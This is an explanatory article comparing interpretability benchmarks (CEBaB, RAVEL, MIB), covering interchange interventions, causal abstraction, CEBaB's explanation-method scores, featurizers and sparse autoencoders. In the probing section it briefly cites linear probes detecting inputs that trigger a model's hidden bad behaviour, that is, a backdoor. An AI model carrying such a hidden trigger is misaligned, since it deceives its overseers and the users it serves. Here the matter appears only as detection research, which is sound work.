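# Benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods: CEBaB, RAVEL and MIB

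## What does it take to test an interpretability method?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and those numbers come with no description of what they do. Interpretability is the field that tries to provide that description. Its methods produce claims such as "this part of the model holds the country a city belongs to" or "these components do the addition", but researchers have long had few shared tests for telling good claims from bad ones.

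A benchmark is a fixed set of data, tasks and scoring rules, so anyone can run a new method on it and compare the score with those of older methods. Three groups have built benchmarks for interpretability methods. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanation methods can predict how a classifier of restaurant reviews responds when one aspect of a review changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can isolate one fact about a city or a person from other facts inside a language model. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding single concepts and methods for finding whole pathways.

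*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem. Researchers grade one family of methods on how accurately it rebuilds a model's internal numbers, another on how much of a behaviour it recovers and a third on how far it shifts the output, even when they use all three for the same job. Papers often show hand-picked examples and leave out simple baselines.

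### Hidden vectors and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a list of numbers for each token and revises that list at each layer. A hidden vector is the list for one token at one layer. Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each hidden vector has 4,096 numbers.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling:

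vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez and colleagues describe it as a shared communication channel, through which a late layer can read what an early one wrote. It is also a bottleneck because the attention heads and MLPs have to pass their results through it, so Huang and colleagues confined their first search for concepts to the residual stream.

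RAVEL and MIB both use "neuron" for a single dimension of a hidden vector. It would be simplest if each concept had its own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appear even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. In the residual stream, no operation treats individual neurons as special, so a concept can just as well lie along a direction that runs across many of them.

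Suppose a model stores a city's continent in the sum of two neurons, *a* + *b*, and its language in their difference, *a* − *b*. Let the vector for Paris be (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and the vector for Tokyo be (2, 6), with sum 8 and difference −4. Copying Tokyo's first neuron into the Paris vector gives (2, 1). The sum is now 3 and the difference 1, so the copy has changed both concepts and matches Tokyo on neither. To change only the continent, we can rewrite the Paris vector as its sum and difference, replace the sum of 4 with Tokyo's 8, and convert back. The result is (5, 3), which has Tokyo's continent and Paris's language.

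A featurizer is a function that rewrites a hidden vector in new coordinates like these, together with a way to convert them back. A feature is one or more of the new coordinates, which a researcher proposes as the place where the model encodes a concept. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes the operation for real networks, which is to rotate the vector, swap the chosen dimensions, and rotate back. Finding the right rotation in 4,096 dimensions is the hard part, and the competing methods differ mostly in how they find it.

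### Why reading a concept is not enough

The older way to look for a concept in a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's value from a hidden vector. A researcher collects hidden vectors for many inputs, labels each with the concept's value, such as the continent of the city in the text, and trains the probe on them. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the vectors contain information about the concept.

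A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand, a network that adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*. The first of its three internal units computes *i* + *j*, the second computes *i* + *j* + *k*, and the third holds *k*. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs the second unit and ignores the others. Given 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit will recover *i* + *j* perfectly, but replacing that unit's value with any other number leaves the output at 6. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network adds *i* and *j* first and then adds *k*.

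More powerful probes make matters worse. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the concern that a complex probe may infer features the network itself does not use. A probe can also fail on a concept that the model does encode, so its failure does not show that the concept is absent. Barez and colleagues still recommend probes for generating hypotheses and for detection. They cite an experiment in which simple linear probes recognised the inputs that trigger a model's hidden bad behaviour, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Detection only requires the information to be present, so this success is not enough to support a claim about mechanism.

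An explanation can likewise be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if it seems reasonable to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. The explanation about adding two numbers first is plausible because many people would do the sum that way.

### Changing one thing inside the model

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing what happens. An intervention sets one of the model's internal values to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, whereas nobody can set the variables of an economy or a brain at will.

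Most values that researchers could write into a hidden vector never occur there on any real input, and a model's behavior in a state it never enters may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Benchmark designers therefore take the new value from a second run of the same model on a counterfactual input, a text that differs from the original in a known way. An interchange intervention runs the model on the original text while setting a feature to the value it takes on the counterfactual input. Researchers also call this activation patching, though that name covers cruder interventions too, such as setting values to zero or adding noise.

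RAVEL's example runs as follows, for a feature that someone has proposed as the home of "continent":

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city". At the last token of "Tokyo", record the feature's value.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of". At the same layer, at the last token of "Paris", overwrite the feature with the Tokyo value and leave every other coordinate alone.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and look at the next word.

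Without the intervention, the model continues with "Europe". If it continues with "Asia" after it, the feature carries the continent and the later layers use it. Because the Tokyo sentence does not ask about continents, this result would also show that the model encodes the continent before a question requires it.

One success is not enough, however, because replacing the whole Paris vector with the whole Tokyo vector might also give "Asia". So the experimenter repeats the feature swap on "People in Paris speak". Swapping a feature that encodes only the continent should leave the answer at "French". If the model switches to "Japanese", the proposed feature also encodes the language.

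The choice of counterfactual matters as much as the choice of feature. If Rome replaced Tokyo, the first test would be worthless, because the right answer is "Europe" with or without the swap. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and they pair originals with counterfactuals in advance so that every method is tested on the same pairs.

Even a clean result may not reveal every place where the model holds the information. If the answer stays at "Europe", the model may be using a second copy stored elsewhere. If the answer changes as it should, other structures with the same function may remain undiscovered. Researchers have found a single direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that it need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

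### Matching an algorithm under intervention

The claim "the model uses the continent" is about one concept. Researchers often want to make the broader claim that a network follows a certain procedure. They write the procedure down as a high-level causal model, which is a small set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. This causal model is a hypothesis about the network that a person supplies.

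In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with addition again. The causal model computes an intermediate sum S = *x* + *y* and then outputs S + *z*. Suppose a network also adds three numbers correctly, and a researcher suspects that a location L in the network holds S. Take (1, 2, 3) as the original input, with answer 6, and (4, 5, 6) as the counterfactual, with answer 15. In the causal model, setting S to its counterfactual value replaces 3 with 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the contents of L from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). If the network also outputs 12, it agrees with the causal model on this pair. If they agree for every pair of inputs, L plays the role of S. Once the same holds for the location that carries *z*, the causal model is called a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description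 that matches both the network's ordinary answers and the effects of interventions on it.

The small network from the probing example fails this test. Its first unit holds 3 on the first input and 9 on the second, as S should, but the output is still 6 after the swap.

A network rarely matches a causal model completely, so researchers measure how closely it does. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. A toy case in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows how this measure can differ from ordinary accuracy. A network with two true-or-false inputs answers all four combinations correctly. The causal model has two intermediate variables, and each allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interventions. The network departs from the causal model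 on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. For large language models, an approximate match is the realistic aim, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

MIB applies the same test to language models. One of its causal models adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable for the carried 1. The original input is "17+25=" and the counterfactual is "30+47=". Adding 7 and 5 produces a carry, but adding 0 and 7 does not, so swapping in the counterfactual's carry changes the variable from 1 to 0. The causal model then outputs 32 instead of the correct sum, 42. If a feature in the language model holds the carry, swapping its value the same way should make the language model answer 32 too. Damage to the vector could produce any number of wrong answers, so 32 is much better evidence than a wrong answer alone would be.

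### Three targets, and a substitute for the truth

The benchmarks apply this logic to different targets. CEBaB tests whether an explanation method can estimate the effect of a real-world concept on a model's output. It uses the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" as an example. If the lobster is changed from excellent to terrible, the classifier's predicted rating may change, and the method has to estimate by how much. It need not locate anything inside the model. The estimate should match the classifier's reaction, which may differ from a human reader's, so the correct estimate for a classifier that ignores food is zero.

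RAVEL and the causal variable track, one of two tracks in MIB, instead test whether a method can locate a concept in a hidden vector. The method supplies a feature, and the benchmark swaps that feature's value. MIB's circuit track tests whether a method can find the components that carry out a task. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and the connections between them, and a method does well if the model's predictions hardly change when counterfactual values replace everything outside the circuit. A method might do well at one of these tests and badly at another, because it can estimate how strongly food affects a rating without finding where the model represents food, or identify important attention heads without showing which concept each one handles.

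Ideally, one would score an interpretability method against the model's true mechanism, but for a trained language model that mechanism is usually unknown, so each benchmark needs a substitute. CEBaB needs the review that the same diner would have written after the same evening with worse food. Since that review does not exist, Abraham and colleagues pay people to edit the original and use the edited version in its place. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues use known facts about cities and other entities to determine what the model should output after a swap. They do not know beforehand how separable the concepts are in a given model, so a perfect score may be impossible for any method. In MIB's variable track, the hypothesised causal model supplies the expected answers. A low score there can mean that the method searched badly or that the hypothesis is wrong, for example because the language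 model does not add by carrying ones.

Methods for finding circuits are even harder to test, because nobody knows in advance the best attainable score for a realistic network. In one case, Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by training a model to contain a circuit they designed. The circuit performs a well-studied task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. They can then check directly which of the circuit's connections a method found and which it missed. However, a network with a designed circuit may be more neatly organized than one that learned from ordinary text, so we can only assume that a method that succeeds on it will also succeed on ordinary models.

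## What does CEBaB measure, and why did a simple baseline win?

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) scores explanation methods on how well they predict the effect of changing a restaurant review on a classifier's output. For each review, the classifier assigns a probability to each rating from one to five stars.

### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to edit the reviews to meet specific goals, such as making a review's view of the food negative, while keeping the rest as it was. The goals covered food, service, ambiance and noise. Each of these four concepts can be positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the review expresses no view on it. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

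Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave the whole text a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the one the edit was meant to produce. At least three of the five raters agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts.

Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. Human ratings rise by 1.84 stars on average when the label for food changes from negative to positive, and by 0.72 when the label for noise does. Abraham and colleagues ran the same comparison on a classifier built from BERT, a small language model from 2018. Its predictions rose by 1.90 stars for food and 0.75 for noise, close to the human figures. For service, its predictions rose by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98, so an explanation of the classifier should estimate the effect of service as 1.42 stars.

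The training data come in two versions. The inclusive set has 11,728 texts, made up of originals and their edits. A model trained on it could learn the effect of each concept by comparing versions of the same review, which is rarely possible with ordinary data. The exclusive set therefore keeps only one version of each review, for a total of 1,755 texts. Abraham and colleagues trained their classifiers on the exclusive set, and none of the explanation methods they compared learned from the edited counterparts.

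### Scoring an estimated effect

The benchmark's central quantity is the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. It is the change in the classifier's output when one concept changes and the rest of the dining experience stays the same. CEBaB measures it with the edited review:

measured effect = output on the edited review − output on the original review

Each output is a list of five probabilities, so the effect is a list of five differences. ICaCE-Error is the distance between the measured effect and the method's estimate, averaged over all the pairs. Lower is better. Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

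- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists, so it depends on both the direction and the size of the effects.
- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores size, and a value of 1 means that the directions are unrelated.
- Normdiff is the difference between the lengths of the two lists and ignores direction.

Suppose a classifier's probabilities for one to five stars are (0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) on an original review and (0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0) after a worker has made the food terrible. The measured effect is (0, 0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4), which has length 0.8. If a method estimates (0, 0.2, 0.2, −0.4, 0), with length 0.49, its errors are:

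L2 = √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.49

cosine = 1 − 0.32 / (0.8 × 0.49) ≈ 0.18

normdiff = 0.8 − 0.49 ≈ 0.31

The estimate points in roughly the right direction but is too small. Doubling every number in it would lower normdiff to 0.18, leave cosine unchanged and raise L2 to 0.57. The three distances can therefore rank the same methods differently.

### What the seven methods estimate

Take the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" again, and suppose we want the effect of making the food negative.

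The baseline, approximate counterfactuals (Approx), finds a substitute for the missing review. A separate model predicts the four concept labels of the lobster review. The method then randomly picks another original review whose labels are the same except that food is negative, such as a complaint about bland pasta and slow service in a pretty room. The estimate is the classifier's output on that review minus its output on the lobster review.

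CONEXP (conditional expectation) takes the classifier's average output over all reviews with negative food and subtracts the average over all reviews with positive food. Every review gets the same estimate. If restaurants with bad food also tend to have bad service, the estimate will include part of the effect of service. S-Learner is meant to separate the effects of food and service. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from all four concept labels, then changes only the food label and takes the difference between the two predictions. Like Approx, it uses predicted labels.

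The remaining four methods work inside the classifier, on its hidden vectors:

- TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) fits a linear boundary between the hidden vectors of reviews that express a view on the food and those that don't. It then measures how quickly each output score changes as the vector moves across that boundary.
- ConceptSHAP uses the same kind of direction for each concept. It computes the output from some of the concepts only, and averages how much adding food changes the result over every combination of the other three.
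- INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to read the food label from the hidden vector, deletes the direction which that classifier relied on, and repeats this ten times. The estimate is the output after the deletions minus the original output.
- CausaLM retrains the language model so that its hidden vectors no longer reveal the food label, while protecting information about the concept most correlated with food. It then compares the new model's output with the original's.

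TCAV originally measured the share of inputs for which a concept raises a class score, and ConceptSHAP divided a model's accuracy among concepts. Abraham and colleagues adapted both to produce estimates of this kind, so a bad score for either method may partly reflect the adaptation.

### The scores on BERT

The table gives the errors for the five-star BERT classifier, averaged over five training runs. The random row comes from subtracting one random list of probabilities from another. "Direction" means the method receives the new value of the concept, and "labels" means it also receives predicted labels for all four concepts.

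| Method | Information at test time | Cosine | L2 | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | direction, labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | direction, labels | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | direction | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| INLP | neither | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | neither | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | neither | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | neither | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
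| Random | neither | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The baseline, Approx, wins clearly only on normdiff. The difference between its 0.61 on cosine and INLP's 0.59 is within the variation between training runs, and S-Learner beats it on L2. These results don't fully support the judgment of Abraham and colleagues that the baseline was best overall, with INLP tied on cosine, which they took as a sign that the field needs better methods.

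An L2 error of 0.81 is also poor in absolute terms. TCAV's estimates were unrelated to the measured direction, and its L2 and normdiff errors were nearly equal, as we would expect if its estimates were close to zero. If they were, a method that always predicted "no change" would score about 0.8 on L2, as good as the baseline. Approx had a clear lead on an easier version of the task, in which the classifier only separates good reviews from bad ones. Its L2 error there was 0.19, against 0.31 for both S-Learner and TCAV.

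INLP does not match Approx on every classifier. Its cosine error was 0.58 on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but 0.74 on an LSTM, an older kind of network, and 1.00 on GPT-2, no better than random. Approx's error stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 on these three classifiers and BERT.

### How much of the ranking comes from unequal information?

Approx and S-Learner receive more information than CONEXP, TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM, and Abraham and colleagues use this to explain why the two outperform the others. TCAV and ConceptSHAP return one estimate per review and concept, regardless of the concept's new value. If a review doesn't mention the food, adding praise should raise the predicted rating and adding a complaint should lower it, so a single estimate can't be right for both.

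INLP and CausaLM have a related problem. They produce hidden vectors that lack a concept, but they can't write in a new value. They can therefore estimate a change from positive or negative to unknown, but CEBaB also scores them on changes from negative to positive. In the human ratings, changing food from negative to unmentioned adds 1.37 stars, while changing it from negative to positive adds 1.84, so even a perfect estimate of the removal would be about half a star too low. For a change from positive to negative, removal accounts for 1.02 of the 1.84 stars lost.

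INLP's scores on BERT fit this account. Removing a complaint usually moves the rating in the same direction as turning it into praise, so the cosine error can be low. But the estimated size of the change will often be wrong, which is consistent with INLP's worse-than-random normdiff error. CausaLM is also limited to removal but did worse than INLP on cosine and L2, so this limitation can't fully explain the scores. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP benefits from using the original classifier, while CausaLM trains a new one.

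*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) later tested a version of the baseline that picks any review with the desired value for the changed concept and ignores the other three concepts. On BERT, its cosine error was 0.62, only slightly worse than Approx's 0.58, so most of the baseline's accuracy about direction seems to come from matching the new value. Matching the other concepts helped more on L2 error, which was 0.96 without it and 0.81 with it.

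Gat and colleagues also averaged the estimate over ten matching reviews instead of one, which reduced Approx's L2 error from 0.81 to 0.68. A matching review by another diner differs in style and complaints, and averaging over several cancels out some of those differences. S-Learner's regression also pools many reviews, which may be why it beat Approx on L2 in the original comparison.

### Learning from counterfactuals

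None of the original seven methods used pairs of original and edited reviews for training. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does. A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on two tasks. It learns to reproduce the classifier's output on ordinary reviews. It also learns to predict the classifier's output on an edited review from the original review and a signal such as "food becomes negative". At test time, it needs only the original review and the signal to predict the edit's effect.

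The signal is an extra token at the end of the review in the input version and an interchange intervention in the hidden-state version. The intervention swaps in a block of the hidden vector from another review that is negative about the food. For BERT, the block is 192 numbers in the tenth layer. Since the proxy gets no other signal about the change, training forces it to keep information about food in that block.

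Trained on 19,684 pairs based on human edits, the input version cut the L2 error on BERT to 0.45, from a previous best of 0.74. Wu and colleagues also tried pairs that needed no human edits, matching each review with an unrelated one that had the desired labels, much as Approx does. Training on 74,574 of these pairs gave an error of 0.63. To check whether the extra data alone explained the gain, they added the human edits to S-Learner's training set, but its error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The improvement seems to come from training directly on the counterfactual outputs.

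A large language model can also write the missing review. Wu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, using human edits as examples in the prompt, and got an L2 error of 0.48 on RoBERTa, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier method. In a later systematic comparison, Gat and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to change one concept and hold the others fixed, ran the classifier on the edited review, and subtracted the classifier's output on the original. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, to imitate CEBaB's human editors.

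Writing a new text for every question is slow, so Gat and colleagues also developed a matching method. It trains an encoder to place each review close to its ChatGPT-written counterfactuals and far from reviews in which the wrong concept has changed. The method then picks the nearest match from a fixed pool, which is up to 1,000 times faster than generating a text.

| Method, explaining BERT | What it learned from | Cosine | L2 | Normdiff |
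|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best original result on each distance | no counterfactuals | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Causal proxy, input version | sampled pairs | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Causal proxy, input version | human edits | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Trained matching | ChatGPT's edits | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| ChatGPT writes the review | three examples in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| T5 writes the review | human edits | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

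The rows come from three papers, but a rough comparison is fair because Approx scored almost the same in Abraham and colleagues' tests as in Gat and colleagues'. Generated reviews also did best at explaining Llama-2, a general chat model that rated the reviews without special training. For its 13-billion-parameter version, the L2 error was 0.33 with ChatGPT's reviews and 0.59 with the trained matching method.

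Matching depends heavily on what is in the pool. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written edits to it, their method's L2 error on BERT fell from 0.70 to 0.14. This shows that the encoder could find a good counterfactual when the pool contained one, but it is not a usable explanation method because the pool included the answers.

### When the counterfactuals don't come from editors

The best methods in the table either learned from human edits or produced something similar. That would be a weakness if human edits were a poor substitute for real counterfactuals. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced human edits with texts from a process they control completely.

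They begin with a causal model of the concepts. In their CV-screening data, for example, an applicant's gender affects the quality label only through education, work experience and similar variables. Equations with random noise set the value of each concept, and GPT-4o turns the values into a personal statement, guided by a template and a fictional persona. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept and recompute every concept that depends on it, keeping the noise, template and persona fixed. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the updated values. They turn off randomness in generation, so any difference between the two texts comes from the intervention. Two other datasets cover disease detection from forum posts and the risk of workplace violence from interviews with nurses. Each has at least eight concepts, and the texts average over 300 words.

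Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models: fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5, plus Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. They report the mean of CEBaB's three distances. They also report order-faithfulness, which compares the effects of two changes to the same text and checks how often the method gets their order right for each output class. Here are the averages over all models and datasets:

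| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE, a newer concept-removal method | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The LEACE figures cover only the open models on the disease data. Language-model counterfactuals, the best method on CEBaB, lost to Approx on *LIBERTy*, and their order-faithfulness was about chance level. Toker and colleagues suggest that on CEBaB a language model mostly has to imitate a person editing a short text, which it does well. In *LIBERTy*, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, and the language model has to estimate by how much. CEBaB's editors were told to keep everything else fixed, so the reversal may come partly from the two benchmarks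 measuring different effects. The *LIBERTy* result therefore doesn't show that the generated reviews were poor counterfactuals for the effect CEBaB measures.

Fine-tuned matching also changed rank. In Gat and colleagues' comparison, a sentence encoder fine-tuned to predict the star rating did no better on average than random matching. The winner's lead in *LIBERTy* also depends on which model it explains. Its error was 0.16 on DeBERTa-v3, an encoder fine-tuned for the same task, but 0.48 on GPT-4o, where Approx had 0.53. The explained models all date from 2024 or earlier. *LIBERTy* uses synthetic texts, which provide exact counterfactuals but are less realistic than CEBaB's.

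Other work has reused CEBaB's reviews or its central idea. *MCCE* (2024) introduces another explanation method and tests it on the reviews with BERT, RoBERTa and a fine-tuned Llama-3. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies individual concept effects to the explanations language models give for their own answers. It counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that it mentions the concepts that influenced the answer.

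### What a good CEBaB score leaves open

CEBaB covers one task and four concepts, and the classifiers in the original comparison were small models fine-tuned for that task. A method could do well on food and service in short reviews but fail on a concept that people express less directly.

The human edits are also noisier than the 99% success rate suggests. In 176 cases, Abraham and colleagues have two edits of the same review with the same goal. The final ratings of the two edits mostly differ by at most one star, but even changing the noise concept from negative to positive moves the average rating by less than one star. Some pairs are plainly bad. One pair in the development set is supposed to isolate the removal of a negative view of the ambiance, but it consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the rating goes from one star to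 five. An explanation method that correctly predicted a small effect for ambiance would get a large error on this pair.

CEBaB also doesn't measure whether a method locates a concept inside the model, which is what RAVEL tests. Approx doesn't use the model's internal states, and TCAV and INLP get no extra credit for finding the right direction in a hidden vector. The hidden-state proxy stores food in a known location, but only because it was trained to, and the original classifier may store food somewhere else.

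The original comparison did not include sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without concept labels to rebuild hidden vectors from a few active features out of a large dictionary. We therefore can't infer from its results whether such features would predict concept effects better or worse than the seven methods did.

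## How do the compared methods find a concept inside a model?

In RAVEL and in MIB's variable track, Huang and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues put every method's features through the same procedure:

1. Choose a hidden vector, which means a layer and a token position. RAVEL's first comparison uses the last token of the entity's name and tries all 32 layers of Llama2-7B. MIB's tries every layer at a few hand-picked tokens for most of its tasks.
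2. Apply a featurizer to the vector *h* from the original input and to the vector *h′* from the counterfactual input.
3. Select the coordinates that make up the feature.
4. Replace those coordinates of *h* with the ones from *h′*.
5. Convert the result back into an ordinary hidden vector and let the model finish its run.

For most of the methods the featurizer is a rotation, and the whole swap comes down to one formula. Let the rows of a matrix W be *k* directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then:

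new vector = *h* + WᵀW(*h′* − *h*)

Multiplying by WᵀW keeps the part of a vector that lies along the *k* directions and drops the rest. The formula therefore replaces the original vector's part along those directions with the counterfactual vector's, and leaves the rest unchanged. To swap individual neurons, we make each row of W the axis of one neuron. Principal component analysis, the adversarial probe, binary masking on neurons and DAS differ only in how they choose W. Sparse autoencoders don't fit the formula.

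### Two concepts on diagonal axes

In the earlier two-neuron model, Paris is at (3, 1) and Tokyo is at (2, 6). Giving Paris Tokyo's continent while keeping its own language requires changing the sum to 8 and leaving the difference at 2.

| What we swap | New vector | Continent, *a* + *b* | Language, *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| First neuron | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Second neuron | (3, 6) | 9 | −3 |
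| Both neurons | (2, 6) | 8 | −4 |
| The diagonal direction | (5, 3) | 8 | 2 |

The first four rows cover every possible mask over the neurons. None gives the right answer, so no amount of training would help. The diagonal direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). Tokyo minus Paris is (−1, 5), and the part of it along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding that part to the Paris vector gives (5, 3).

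*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced DAS, includes a small network in which the same mistake produces a wrong answer. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if its two neurons add up to more than 1.8. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 for the inputs 1 and 1.

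If the original inputs are 0 and 1 and we replace the first input's value with the one from the second run, the answer should become "true". Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If we instead undo the 20-degree rotation, swap the first coordinate and reapply the rotation, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". A researcher who only tried swapping individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not keep its first input separate.

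### Coordinates learned from hidden vectors alone

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of hidden vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on until there are as many directions as neurons. It needs no information about concepts. In the two-neuron model, PCA would return the two diagonals if continent and language varied independently across cities and by different amounts. If they were correlated, as they are for real cities, PCA would return different directions.

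PCA doesn't identify which of its directions correspond to a concept such as "continent", so Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the continent from the PCA coordinates. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty) pushes most of them to zero, and the coordinates whose weights stay above a threshold become the feature. This mostly selected the first few principal components, whatever feature size they tried.

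In the standard design of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, set out, an encoder computes the features *f* and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

*f* = ReLU(W₁(*h* − b₂) + b₁)

*ĥ* = W₂*f* + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches features off. Each column of W₂ is one direction in the SAE's dictionary, and the matching number in *f* is the amount of it to add. (W₁ and W₂ have nothing to do with the matrix W above.) Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

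loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the feature values, which favours descriptions that use few features. A larger λ gives sparser features and usually a worse reconstruction. Researchers hope that sparsity will push each dictionary entry towards a single recognisable concept, but the loss doesn't require this. The standard loss also doesn't depend on what the model later does with the vector.

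SAEs have many variants. A top-*k* SAE keeps only the *k* largest features for each vector, and an end-to-end SAE adds a penalty for changing the model's output. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained their own SAEs, with 16,384 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. For each type of entity, they used 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention entities from the training set. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues used ready-made SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

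### Reconstruction error

Rotating a vector and then rotating it back recovers the original vector, apart from rounding error. An SAE's reconstruction always differs from the original in practice, so putting it into the model can change the model's behaviour even before any feature is swapped.

Chaudhary and Geiger measured how many correct answers GPT-2 small loses when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a hidden vector. They picked 40 cities whose country and continent the model identifies correctly, replaced the vector at the city's name, and asked about the cities again. At layer 1, the model kept 95% of its correct answers with the best of four public SAEs, about half with two others, and almost none with the fourth. At layer 5, it kept between 61% and 90%, depending on the SAE. With neurons or DAS directions as coordinates, it kept all its correct answers.

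The size of an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how many correct answers the model loses. At layer 5, one SAE had more than twice the reconstruction error of another, yet the model kept about as many correct answers with either. The loss presumably depends on whether the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct matters for the question.

In RAVEL's comparison, Huang and colleagues convert SAE features back with the decoder alone, so the reconstruction error affects every intervention. Mueller and colleagues avoid this in MIB by adding the original input's error back after the swap:

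new vector = W₂*f*_new + b₂ + (*h* − *ĥ*)

Suppose an SAE rebuilds the Paris vector (3, 1) as (2.7, 1.2), which leaves an error of (0.3, −0.2). Swapping a feature adds (2, 2) to the rebuilt vector and gives (4.7, 3.2). Adding the error back gives (5, 3), the vector we wanted. If we swap nothing, adding the error back gives (3, 1), so the model behaves exactly as it did without the SAE.

This repair does not recover information that the SAE failed to encode. The error comes from the original input, so any information about the continent that the features miss keeps its Paris value after the swap. If the features captured only three of the four units by which the sums for Paris and Tokyo differ, the new sum would be 7 instead of 8. Even swapping every feature in the dictionary wouldn't produce the Tokyo vector, unless the SAE made the same error on both cities.

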